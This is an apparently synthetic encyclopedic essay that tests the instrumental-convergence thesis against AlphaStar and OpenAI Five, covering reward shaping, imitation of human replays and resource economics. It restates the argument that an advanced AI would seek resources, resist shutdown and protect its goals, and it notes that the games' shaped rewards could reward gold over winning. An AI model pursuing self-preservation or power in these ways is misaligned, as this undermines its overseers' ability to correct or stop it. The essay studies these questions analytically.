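# Instrumental subgoals within single games of StarCraft and Dota: what AlphaStar and OpenAI Five show about instrumental convergence

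## Instrumental convergence and the two games

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same instrumental subgoals. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is an intermediate state the agent pursues because reaching it helps achieve the final goal. For example, one person may save money to buy a house and another to pay for a political campaign. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use the claim to argue that a machine with a harmless final goal might hoard resources and resist shutdown.

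Instrumental convergence began as an argument about machines that did not yet exist. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five reached professional strength at StarCraft II and Dota 2, two video games in which players gather resources, take territory and search for the enemy. Both systems did all three, but this does not show that they did so as a means to winning, let alone that agents with other goals would do the same.

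### The thesis of Omohundro and Bostrom

The argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It should try to stay on, even without a built-in fear of death, because it plays no chess while it is off. Omohundro (2016) later condensed this point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

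The other drives follow in the same way. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the conference talk that went with the paper, he pointed out that a chess robot that makes its algorithms more efficient will play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. It has an equally strong reason to protect its goal, because changing that goal would, judged by its present goal, spoil every later game. It will also seek space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement, the robot forms subgoals to acquire more computing resources, which it needs to run its algorithms, and more money, which would pay for chess books and tutors.

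Omohundro drew these conclusions from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in circles, and others can exploit it. He expected self-improving systems to find and remove such faults in themselves until they behaved like the rational agents of economic theory, each maximising the expected value of a fixed utility function. The convergence claim does not require this strong assumption.

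The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued for instrumental convergence without assuming that agents are fully coherent, only that they are skilled at working out means to ends. He doubted that agents have any strong general reason to remove every inconsistency, since a somewhat incoherent agent loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it. He proposed that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them raises an agent's chance of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. People usually cite four items, combining cognitive enhancement and better technology as better capabilities. Later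 writers often group them all as power, roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from one's present position.

Bostrom attached conditions to nearly every instrumental goal he listed, and these conditions matter for the games. An agent has an instrumental reason to preserve itself only if its goal extends some way into the future. It has reason to seek better technology only if the benefits outweigh what it gives up to get it. Agents that compete with others of similar strength may not benefit from gathering more resources, and Bostrom conceded that nobody fully understood how rivalry complicates his thesis. He also thought that agents become more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons as they become more intelligent, and he wrote mainly about hypothetical agents far beyond human ability. A game-playing program that sought resources would therefore show that the pattern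 can appear well below that level, but a program's failure to seek them would be only weak evidence against his thesis.

### Episodes, policies and rewards

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both learned by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment and receives numbers called rewards, and a training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The algorithm does this by adjusting the agent's policy, the function that turns what the agent has observed so far into a probability for each possible next action. In both systems, the policy is a large neural network. An episode is one complete run of the task, which in these games is a single match. After each match the environment resets, and nothing the agent gathered carries over.

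That reset distinguishes these agents from Omohundro's robot, which seeks computers and money, things outside the chessboard, so that it can play more and better chess in future. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could gather only what was inside one match. It is also imprecise to say that a trained policy has a final goal. The training algorithm uses reward as a signal, and a policy trained on wins need not contain any representation of winning. Treating winning as the agent's final goal is an interpretation of its behaviour, though one that fits these agents well enough to start from.

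### The two games

StarCraft II is a war game, usually between two players, who each choose one of three fictional races with different units and buildings. A player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers collect minerals and gas, which pay for more workers, buildings, soldiers and vehicles, and for research that unlocks stronger ones. In *StarCraft II*, the paper that introduced the game as an environment for AI research, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) reduced winning to a sequence: accumulate resources, construct production buildings, amass an army, and eliminate all the opponent's buildings. Purchases compete with each other, since minerals spent on a worker cannot buy a soldier, and the worker earns back its price only if the base survives long enough.

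*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a game between two teams of five, based in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. Weak soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, walk in streams from each base towards the other and attack whatever they meet. By killing creeps and enemy heroes, a hero earns gold to buy items and experience that strengthens its abilities. A hero who dies comes back after a wait. A team wins by destroying the other's ancient, the large structure at the centre of its base. To reach it, the team ordinarily has to break through the defensive towers that guard the routes between the bases.

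In both games, fog of war hides the map except near a player's own units and buildings. To learn what the opponent is building, a StarCraft II player must scout, which means sending a unit to look. In Dota 2, the five teammates share what they see. Matches in both games are long for reinforcement learning. AlphaStar's lasted roughly ten minutes and contained thousands of actions. A Dota 2 game takes about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five made around 20,000 successive choices, compared with the 80 moves that Berner and colleagues describe as usual for chess.

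*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports AlphaStar's main result. Playing anonymously on the game's official online ladder, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. A preliminary version, presented that January in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), had already beaten two professionals 5–0 each, under looser conditions that let it observe the visible parts of the map without moving a camera. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items.

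### The convergence list inside the games

Some items on the list have obvious counterparts in a match, and others have none.

| Item | StarCraft II | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Mining minerals and gas; founding new bases beside fresh deposits | Collecting gold and experience |
| Space, as a resource | Map control | Map control |
| Better capabilities: technology | Research; more advanced buildings and units | Items; stronger abilities |
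| Better capabilities: information | Scouting | Looking into the fog; placing wards, small objects that give sight |
| Better capabilities: improving one's own reasoning | None | None |
| Self-preservation | Keeping buildings and units alive | Protecting the ancient; keeping heroes alive |
| Preserving one's final goal | None | None |

Map control means being able to move, gather resources and see in part of the map while preventing the opponent from doing the same. It counts as an instrumental subgoal here because Omohundro listed space among the basic resources, though in a match it also helps a player collect the other resources and gain information.

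The two rows are blank because no action in either game can change the network's parameters or the rewards that shaped them. The training process changes those from outside, and the agent can't speed this up or resist it. An opponent can destroy an agent's whole base without altering what the agent is trying to do. Nothing that happens in a match could therefore be evidence for or against the claim that agents protect their goals, a motive Bostrom considered in a sense more fundamental than survival.

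Self-preservation fits these games only loosely. AlphaStar is not any particular unit or building, and the program survives every defeat. A StarCraft II player loses when all their buildings are destroyed, so keeping at least one standing is already part of the goal of winning, and the agent doesn't need to discover it as a means. The same is true of defending the Ancient in Dota 2. Keeping individual units and heroes alive is a better example of an instrumental subgoal, because a player can lose many of them and still win, and can benefit from sacrificing some on purpose. Attacking the enemy raises a similar difficulty, because Bostrom expected agents to eliminate threats as a means to their goals, while in StarCraft II destroying the opponent's buildings is the goal.

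Scouting closely fits Bostrom's argument that agents will value many kinds of information instrumentally. He used the standard measure of the value of information, which is the expected result of the best decisions made with it minus the expected result of the best decisions made without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an opponent attacks early with probability 0.3 and otherwise builds up an economy. A cautious defence wins 60% of the time against either plan. Expanding one's own economy wins 80% of the time against the slow plan and 20% against the early attack. Without scouting, the better choice is to expand, which wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of games. With reliable scouting, the player expands against the slow plan and defends against the attack, and wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 74%. The information is worth 12 percentage points, so a scout is worth sending if doing so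 lowers the chance of winning by less than that. If the player already knew that no early attack was coming, the same scout would be worth nothing. An agent that values information only as a means should therefore scout less as its uncertainty shrinks, or as the information stops affecting its plans.

### Four tests

Competent players mine, control the map and scout, so the fact that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did these things is only weak evidence of instrumental convergence. An agent could mine because it was rewarded for mining, or because it had copied people who mine. Four tests help distinguish between the possible explanations.

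1. The reward test: was the behaviour unrewarded in itself?
2. The origin test: did the agent learn the behaviour, as opposed to copying it from humans or running a script?
3. The switching test: does the agent pursue it when it helps to win, and drop it when it does not?
4. The convergence test: does the behaviour recur under different final goals?

StarCraft II illustrates the reward test. The game computes a running score that rises as a player mines, and in 2017 Vinyals and colleagues offered it as a training signal alongside the result of the game, which is scored 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. An agent trained on the running score has reason to mine even when mining doesn't help it win, whereas an agent trained on the result benefits from mining only through its effect on the outcome. OpenAI Five was rewarded directly for collecting resources, so it is unclear whether it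 gathered gold as a means to winning or as an end in itself. A behaviour that fails the test because it was directly rewarded may still have been instrumental, since the agent might have learned it without that reward.

Imitation can also make it unclear whether a policy gathers resources because they help it win. A policy trained to predict the actions in recorded human games will send workers to the minerals because people do, and it needs no reason of its own. AlphaStar was first trained this way, and then by reinforcement learning. Scripted behaviour is a clearer case. OpenAI's engineers wrote rules for the order in which heroes buy items, so those purchases reflect the engineers' judgement about what wins.

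The switching test rests on Bostrom's remark that an intelligent agent will resist changes to its final goals but will routinely revise its subgoals in the light of new information. A Dota 2 team that is one blow from destroying the ancient gains nothing by turning back for gold. An agent that turns back anyway either values gold for itself, follows a fixed habit or plays badly, and the recording alone may not show which. Passing the test does not prove that an agent reasons from ends to means. A network might instead have thousands of conditional habits, each of which training kept because it won games, and these would make it gather and stop gathering at the right moments. The difference hardly matters in familiar situations but matters a good deal for predicting behaviour elsewhere. Bostrom's argument depends on agents recognising their reasons for pursuing a subgoal, and an agent that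 acts from habit may not do so in circumstances that training never covered.

The reward, origin and switching tests concern whether a behaviour is instrumental. Only the convergence test concerns whether agents with other goals would adopt it too, and the two games provide little evidence on that. Bostrom's thesis covers a range of both final goals and situations. Matches vary the situation widely, with different opponents, maps, races and heroes, but they hardly vary the goal. If two agents both gather resources, the reason may simply be that both aim to win. A direct test would put agents with different goals into the same game and observe which of them still mine. One agent might try to last as long as possible, another to reach a far corner of the map, and a third to lose quickly. The preliminary version of AlphaStar came slightly closer to this test, because DeepMind gave its training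 agents different objectives, such as winning while building more of a particular unit, but it still trained them to beat opponents.

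## What the agents were rewarded for and what they copied from humans

OpenAI rewarded its Dota 2 agents directly for gold, experience, health and the destruction of enemy towers, so most of the candidate behaviours in OpenAI Five fail the reward test. DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar for little except the result of the game, but it first trained the agent to copy people who already mined, expanded and scouted, so those behaviours are weak evidence for a different reason. The training records show fairly exactly which behaviours each problem affects.

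### OpenAI Five's shaped reward

A terminal reward is given only at the end of the game, for winning or losing, while a shaped reward is also given for events along the way. Berner and colleagues wanted the policy most likely to beat professional players, but they trained it on a shaped reward because of the credit assignment problem. After about 20,000 choices, the final result alone gives the training algorithm very little information about which choices led to it. They set the following weights.

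| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Spending gold on items without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining or losing health | 2, times the change as a share of full health | The hero |
| Gaining or losing mana, which powers abilities | 0.75, times the change as a share of full mana | The hero |
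| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Last hit: striking the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | The hero |
| Deny: killing a friendly creep before the enemy can | 0.15 | The hero |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a shrine, a building that heals | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
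| Destroying the last enemy barracks | 4 more | Every hero on the team |
| Damaging the enemy ancient | 5, times the damage as a share of its full health | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items from the shop | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Leaving an assigned lane | −0.15 per second | The hero |

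The penalties for killing heroes and creeps offset part of the reward the agent gets from the gold and experience those kills bring. OpenAI thought the total was too high without them. For buildings, the agent gets two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building loses health and the last third when it is destroyed.

OpenAI Five's reward for a hero's health changes fastest near death. If x is the fraction of full health that a hero has left, its health is scored as (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, which is 0 at death and 1 at full health. This score has a weight of 2, so a fall from full health to half lowers the reward by 0.56, and a fall from half to zero lowers it by 1.44. Dying subtracts a further 1, as much as gaining 167 gold adds. These rewards give the agent a direct reason to keep its hero alive, and to take most care when the hero is weak.

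OpenAI then adjusted the raw rewards in several ways. It subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes summed to zero. This rewarded heroes for protecting things as well as taking them, because a hero who saved a friendly tower or kept an enemy away from gold prevented a deduction from its own team's rewards.

A setting called team spirit, written τ, controlled how far teammates shared their rewards. If hero i earns a raw reward of ρᵢ, and the average over its team is ρ̄, the hero receives

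rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero gains 500 gold, worth 3 points, while its teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0.3, where OpenAI Five's training began, that hero receives 2.28 points and each of the other four receives 0.18. At τ = 1, where training ended, all five receive 0.6. The team's total is 3 in both cases. By the end of training, a hero gave up no reward by leaving gold for a teammate, as long as the teammate collected it.

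Finally, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes since the start of the game. Heroes grow so much stronger during a game that late fights produce far more gold and experience than early ones, and without this correction training would have concentrated on the late game.

This changes how much gold is worth relative to a win. Before the zero-sum subtraction, each of the five heroes receives a reward of 5 for a win, or 25 across the team. At minute 0, each unit of gold gives a reward of 0.006, so about 4,200 gold is worth as much as a win. By minute 30, the decay has reduced the reward for gold to 0.006 × 0.6³, or about 0.0013 per unit, so it takes about 19,300 gold to match a win. Destroying a barracks at minute 0 would give a reward of 30 across the team, more than a win, though no team could destroy one so early.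 At minute 30, it gives about 6.5.

The reward for each unit of gold shrinks during a game, which weakens one of the tests that recorded games might otherwise provide. If OpenAI Five stops collecting gold late in a game and marches on the enemy base, it may have learned that more gold would no longer help it win, but the shrinking reward also favours that switch. Heroes collect gold faster as the game goes on, which partly offsets the shrinking reward, and the reward weights alone don't show which effect is larger.

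These figures give the value of each reward when it arrives, but training discounted future rewards, so a reward counted for less the further away it was. The horizon is the length of time over which future rewards still count appreciably, and OpenAI lengthened it during training from 60 seconds to 840. With a horizon of H, a reward a time t away keeps about e^(−t/H) of its value. Even at 840 seconds, a win half an hour away keeps only about 12%. At the start of such a game, the win is worth about 2.9 to the whole team, the same as 490 gold collected immediately. An agent that gathers gold in the opening minutes is therefore responding mainly to rewards it will receive well before the end. In early training, with the 60-second horizon, a distant win counted for practically nothing.

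### Could the shaped reward pull away from winning?

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one family of shaped rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the game, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever play moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied at each step. In the discounted sum of these additions over a whole game, the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the sum is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same however the agent plays. An agent could earn points for gold under such a scheme, but it would lose them by the end, so it would have no lasting reason to gather gold beyond its effect on the result.

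Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on this idea and acknowledged that the guarantee does not hold for it. An agent keeps its reward for gold after spending or losing the gold, and the reward is not deducted when the game ends. A policy that collects a lot of gold could therefore score higher than one that wins slightly more often.

An accidental finding during the project suggests that the gap between the shaped reward and winning was real. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member found that setting a certain group of 128 learned parameters to zero made the agent stronger, with a win rate of about 55% against the unaltered version. Training had never found this improvement, and Berner and colleagues believe this was because the shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate rose. The example is small, and they could not explain why zero was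 a special value for those parameters.

Human knowledge also entered OpenAI Five through its rewards, though the system hardly used human games. OpenAI (2018), describing an earlier version, wrote that the reward consisted mostly of the figures players use to judge how they are doing, such as their wealth, kills and deaths. Team members drew up the list at the start from their own familiarity with Dota 2 and later made only minor changes. In effect, they rewarded intermediate goals that people already knew help to win the game. OpenAI Five would have been much better evidence for instrumental convergence if it had arrived at the same goals from a reward based only on the game's result.

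The table omits one familiar goal, vision. OpenAI gave the agents no reward for seeing an enemy, uncovering part of the map or placing a ward.

### Scripts and human data in OpenAI Five

The policy did not make every decision. Hand-written rules controlled four parts of the game at the time of the match against the world champions:

- the order in which each hero improved its abilities;
- which items a hero bought, including the healing items and other consumables that the rules kept in stock until a certain point in the game;
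- which six items a hero kept ready for use, with up to three more in reserve;
- the movements of the courier.

Berner and colleagues give mostly historical reasons for this. They started with few actions under the policy's control, handed over more as the project went on, and saw no need to continue once the agent was superhuman. For the origin test, this means that only part of OpenAI Five's handling of resources was learned. The policy learned to collect gold, and a hero near a shop could choose when to buy, but the engineers' script chose the item. The main exception is buyback, a payment that returns a dead hero to the game at once. A script controlled buyback until December 2018, when OpenAI gave the choice to the policy, so it is one of the few places where the agent itself weighed one use of gold against another.

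The use of wards was also partly scripted and partly learned. The June 2018 version played without them. In the final system, scripted rules decided which hero bought wards, using the network's prediction of which teammates would finish the game poorest, because human teams traditionally give that job to their poorest players. The policy then decided when and where to place them. We might therefore learn something about what the agent valued from its placement of wards, but not from their purchase.

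OpenAI Five learned almost entirely by self-play, with four-fifths of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It began with random parameters, and in its first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. Human games were used only to vary the heroes' items. OpenAI randomly altered the scripted item lists during training to prepare the agent for opponents with unusual equipment, and it drew the substitutes from the items that people usually buy for each hero. The policy was never trained to predict human actions, so whatever it learned about moving, fighting and collecting did not come from imitation.

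### AlphaStar's terminal reward

DeepMind's main reward was much simpler. Vinyals and colleagues gave the agent +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. They wanted the reward to reflect the true goal of winning, so they applied no discount, and a late win counted as much as an early one. Judged by this reward alone, AlphaStar passes the reward test for mining, expanding, scouting and preserving its army.

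This description fits the agents that played on the public ladder in 2019, but not quite the preliminary version. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, reported from the details then public that some of the preliminary version's training agents were also rewarded for exploiting particular other agents. The preliminary version played the professional matches, so recordings of those matches show agents with more mixed incentives. The ladder agents did not descend from them. When DeepMind (2019) announced the final results that October, it explained that the new training population started only from agents trained on human games.

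### Learning from 971,000 human games

The difficulty with AlphaStar is that it began by imitating humans. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained it on 971,000 replays by players rated above 3,500 on the game's scale, the top 22%. At each step, the network received what the player could observe and assigned probabilities to the options for each part of the next action: what to do, with which units and where. The algorithm then adjusted the network to make the human's actual choice more probable. DeepMind trained one policy for each of the three races, then trained them further on 16,000 replays in which a player rated above 6,200 had won.

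The imitation agents played competently, although nothing in this procedure requires the network to represent winning. They reached an average ladder rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players, before receiving any reward for winning. DeepMind (2019) reported that in the preliminary version, the agent trained only by imitation beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games.

Nobody reaches such a rating without a working economy, so AlphaStar could already gather and spend resources well when reinforcement learning began. This is the strongest reason not to treat its mining as something it discovered while learning to win. However, the final round of imitation used only winners' games, which favoured behaviour associated with winning. In games between two Protoss players, this raised the win rate against the built-in opponent from 87% to 96%. Even so, AlphaStar was still copying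 ways of winning that human players had worked out.

Reinforcement learning later raised the agents' average rating across the three races to about 6,050, some 2,350 points above the imitation agents. The rating does not measure which behaviours improved, because an agent could gain hundreds of points by controlling its soldiers better while still running its economy the way it had learned from people.

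### How human play stayed in the training

DeepMind kept the agents close to human play throughout training, rather than using the replays only as a starting point. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of air units. Building aircraft takes a long sequence of correct steps, and an agent that fights well with ground units will lose more often than before if it switches to aircraft and uses them badly. By experimenting at random, it would almost never discover both the whole sequence and the skill to use the aircraft. This matters for the convergence argument because a means can be useful for nearly any goal and still be too hard for a learning agent to find.

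One of DeepMind's methods was to penalise the agent throughout training for departing from the imitation policy. The training algorithm measured the gap between the two policies' action probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. It multiplied this divergence by a weight and added the result to the loss it was minimising. In an invented example, the imitation policy sends a new worker to the minerals with probability 0.95 and otherwise does something else. An agent that sends the worker there with probability 0.90 has a divergence of about 0.02. One that does so only half the time has a divergence of about 0.5 or 0.8, depending on which distribution is the reference. The penalty therefore pushed the agent to keep mining like a human whether or not mining helped it win.

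The other device was a summary of a human strategy, which Vinyals and colleagues call the statistic z. From each replay they extracted the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, in order, and recorded which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The policy received z as an input. They set z to zero in a tenth of the imitation training, so the policy also learned to play without a strategy to follow.

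During reinforcement learning, the main agents often received a z drawn at random from the human data and earned extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for following it. For the opening, the pseudo-reward depended on the edit distance between the human's list and the agent's, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. For the later record, it depended on the number of entries that differed. Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%. If the human had founded a second base early, the agent could earn a reward for doing the same, whether or not it helped the agent win.

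The pseudo-rewards are the main way AlphaStar falls short on the reward test, but only a limited one. They rewarded resemblance to a particular human plan, not minerals as such, so they could favour a small economy as easily as a large one. They were also strong enough to shape a whole strategy. To obtain test opponents, DeepMind trained agents with z fixed to chosen plans, including an early rush with defensive cannons. On the public ladder, AlphaStar played without z and was free to choose its own opening. Berner and colleagues noted a parallel with their own system, in which they had scripted item purchases, while DeepMind had guided comparable decisions with statistics from human games.

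Some traces of imitation survived to the end of training. AlphaStar's interface let it select any group of units anywhere on the map and aim more precisely outside its camera view than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities, which they attribute to what it had learned from humans. If human habits of using the controls persisted through 44 days of reinforcement learning, human habits of scouting or expanding could have persisted too.

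AlphaStar's differences from human play are therefore better evidence of instrumental subgoals than its similarities. An agent that mines as people do may be following its initial training and avoiding the penalty for departing from human play. If it consistently builds more workers than people do, it does so despite the penalty, most likely because the extra workers helped it win. This inference is not certain, because neural networks also change in ways that serve no purpose, but it gives researchers something specific to look for in the recorded games.

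### Which behaviours could count as instrumental

In OpenAI Five, scouting comes closest to passing both the reward test and the origin test. It earned no reward, the policy did not learn it from human games, and the policy chose where to place its wards. Scouting does help with things that were rewarded, since a hero who sees an enemy coming can attack first or escape. The policy may therefore have scouted more for gold and survival than for victory, but scouting would be instrumental in either case.

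OpenAI rewarded its agents for destroying the towers and barracks that help a team control territory, but not for holding the ground between them. AlphaStar's entries in the table are nearly all the same, because it imitated every kind of action that human players take. A "yes" in the table means that the shaped rewards or the human data could explain the behaviour instead of instrumental convergence. Training runs without those rewards or that data can help test this.

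| Behaviour | System | Rewarded directly | Copied from humans | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | OpenAI Five | Yes: gold and experience | No | Partly: choice of items and order of abilities |
| Resources | AlphaStar | No, except through pseudo-rewards for human build orders | Yes | No |
| Territory | OpenAI Five | Partly: towers, shrines and barracks, and a penalty for leaving assigned lanes | No | No |
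| Territory | AlphaStar | No, except where a human build order included a new base | Yes | No |
| Scouting | OpenAI Five | No | No | Partly: buying wards, but not placing them |
| Scouting | AlphaStar | No | Yes | No |
| Survival | OpenAI Five | Yes: health and a penalty for death | No | Partly: buying healing items |
| Survival | AlphaStar | No, except that losing every building loses the game | Yes | No |

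## Gathering and spending resources in recorded games

Early versions of both systems attacked quickly, and later versions gathered more before attacking. OpenAI Five also switched between gathering and fighting as its position changed, which is the behavior the switching test is meant to detect. AlphaStar built more workers than professional players thought useful, but it is harder to judge because nobody seems to have checked whether it stopped once extra workers no longer helped it win.

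### When OpenAI Five gathered and when it fought

Berner and colleagues based their account of OpenAI Five's play on human players' comments. They warned that its style was hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward had probably influenced it. Early in training, OpenAI Five tended to fight in large groups rather than gather resources for later. When it gained an early advantage, it won in under 20 minutes. When the enemy avoided early fights, OpenAI Five fell far behind, could not recover, and lost games that often lasted over 45 minutes.

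These early agents already received a reward for every unit of gold, so that reward was not enough to make them gather patiently. Fights also brought immediate gold and experience. Training began with a 60-second horizon, and many of the benefits of a richer, stronger hero came later than that. Lengthening the horizon may therefore have helped change the agents' style, though Berner and colleagues do not give a cause.

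Later versions of OpenAI Five concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams commonly do. This is the best evidence in the Dota 2 games that the agent used gold as a means. Even with team spirit at its highest, the gold reward gave heroes no reason to leave gold to the strongest hero. The advantage had to come from what a strong hero could do with the gold, such as winning fights, destroying towers or collecting more gold. The engineers still had some influence on this behavior, because their item lists determined how each hero could turn gold into strength.

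The later agent also used large group battles to press a significant advantage, but avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. Other rewards can explain this difference, though the shrinking reward for gold can't, because gold was worth the same to both teams at any given minute. A team that is ahead can expect to win fights and destroy towers, while a team that is behind can expect its heroes to die, and it loses 1 point for each death. An agent that pursued only these rewards, and not victory, would also fight when ahead and gather when behind. OpenAI Five's gathering therefore depended on circumstances, as the switching test requires, but the agent may have been trying to win fights rather than the game.

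If a team could finish the game but kept gathering gold, that would be clearer evidence that it valued gold for itself. OpenAI's reward could make this worthwhile. Suppose a team can certainly win at minute 30, and the horizon is 840 seconds. Waiting one minute multiplies the present value of the win by e^(−60/840), or about 0.93. The win is worth 25 points to the whole team, so waiting reduces its value by about 1.7 points. Gold is worth about 0.0013 points per unit at that stage, so waiting increases the total reward if the team can collect about 1,300 more gold than the enemy during that minute. At minute 40, it would need about 2,200 more. This calculation leaves out the rewards for experience, which favor waiting, and for destroying buildings, which favor finishing.

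OpenAI Five tended to press its advantage, which suggests that it did not usually wait like this, but that general description doesn't show whether it finished games as soon as it could. Many of the public games don't show this either. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won, mostly because they were losing, so in those games the agent never had to choose between gathering more resources and destroying the ancient.

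### OpenAI Five's readiness to spend

The final agent used up resources more readily than people do, and was quicker to use abilities with long cooldowns (the wait before a hero can use an ability again). Human players tend to save both in case a better opportunity comes along. This apparent lack of hoarding is weak evidence that the agent valued resources only as a means, because it kept its reward for gold after spending the gold. An agent that valued gold for itself, in the way the reward encouraged, would have had no reason to save it.

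For part of the game, OpenAI's scripts automatically bought replacements for consumable items, such as those that heal a hero, so rationing them was less useful to the policy than to a human player. Abilities are slightly better evidence than consumables, because using one often uses mana, and the agent lost reward when its mana fell. But the loss was small and temporary. The agent lost 0.15 points for using a fifth of a hero's mana, and regained them as the mana recovered.

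The agent may also have learned to spend quickly when its horizon was short. With a 60-second horizon, an opportunity one minute away had to be about 2.7 times as good as the present one to be worth waiting for, compared with only about 7% better with an 840-second horizon. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five kept many characteristics from early training as its play became more human, and its readiness to spend could have been one of them.

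The policy had a reason to save gold because it could buy back dead heroes. But a recording of a hero holding gold in reserve could reflect human advice, since Berner and colleagues thank Adam Michalik in their acknowledgements for a "buyback saving strategy".

### When a StarCraft worker pays for itself

The switching test can be more exact in StarCraft II because a worker has a fixed price and a measurable return. A worker costs 50 minerals and takes about 12 seconds to build. *Economy Management for Newbs*, a guide by a player of the original StarCraft, gives the same price for that game's drone. Spawning Tool, a site that publishes build orders from replays, lists a 2024 game in which MaNa, one of the two professionals who had lost 5–0 to AlphaStar, started one worker at the beginning and the next 12 seconds later.

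Each added worker brings in less as a base fills up. In *SC2 Optimal worker saturation*, a 2010 discussion started by SubtleArt, a player called Volshok measured the income from one base in a test version of the game. Six workers collected about 248 minerals, 10 collected 419, 14 collected 590, 18 collected 705 and 22 collected 762. These figures seem to cover one minute on the game's clock, which then ran about 1.4 times as fast as real time at the speed used in competition. If so, each of the first 14 workers brought in about 59 minerals per real minute.

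*A Treatise on the Economy of SCII*, a later analysis by a player, explains that workers become less efficient only when more than 16 mine the same group of mineral deposits. Extending Volshok's rate from 14 workers to 16 gives an income of about 674 minerals per minute on the game's clock. The next six workers together add only about 88, or about 20 each per minute of real time. One of the first 16 workers therefore mines back its price in about 51 seconds, or 63 seconds after the player starts building it. One of the next six does so about 2 minutes and 42 seconds after the player starts building it.

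If T seconds remain in the game, with T at least 12, and a worker adds r minerals per minute, its net return is r(T − 12)/60 − 50. The table gives approximate results that ignore the time the worker spends walking to the minerals.

| Time left when the player starts building | Net return, first 16 workers | Net return, workers 17 to 22 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | +233 minerals | +46 minerals |
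| 3 minutes | +115 minerals | +6 minerals |
| 1 minute | −3 minerals | −34 minerals |
| 30 seconds | −32 minerals | −44 minerals |

An agent whose only goal is to win should stop building workers even earlier than the table suggests. Minerals help it win only if it can turn them into soldiers and get those soldiers to the fighting before the game is decided. If this takes another 40 seconds, even one of the first 16 workers needs about 103 seconds to help. An agent that predicts the decisive battle will come in one minute should therefore spend the 50 minerals a worker costs on its army instead. It may need to start building workers again if the game looks likely to continue after the battle.

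Workers also take up room that soldiers could use, because a player's workers and army together can't exceed a population of 200. On a later page of *SC2 Optimal worker saturation*, another player calculated that four full bases would need at least 120 workers for the fastest mining, but doubted that an army limited to the remaining 80 places could defend them. The player suggested stopping at about 100 workers, however many bases there were. Adding workers beyond that point could raise income but make defeat more likely.

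Stopping worker production near the end of a game does not prove that an agent values minerals only as a means. An agent that wanted to finish with as many minerals as possible would also avoid buying a worker that could not mine back the minerals spent on it. Unlike an agent that used minerals only to win, however, it would leave them unspent when soldiers could win the game, and it would delay winning so that its workers could keep mining. An agent that valued workers themselves would keep building them to the end, as would one that had learned a habit of constant production.

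### AlphaStar's extra workers

DeepMind reported that early in training, agents in the preliminary version of AlphaStar favoured risky early attacks, including rushes with Photon Cannons (defensive buildings) and Dark Templars (invisible soldiers). Later agents abandoned these for other strategies, such as strengthening their economy by putting more workers than usual at one base. This resembles OpenAI Five's move away from early fighting, although DeepMind did not reward its agents for minerals. A likely reason is that quick attacks stopped working as opponents learned to defend against them, so an agent needed an economy that could support a longer game.

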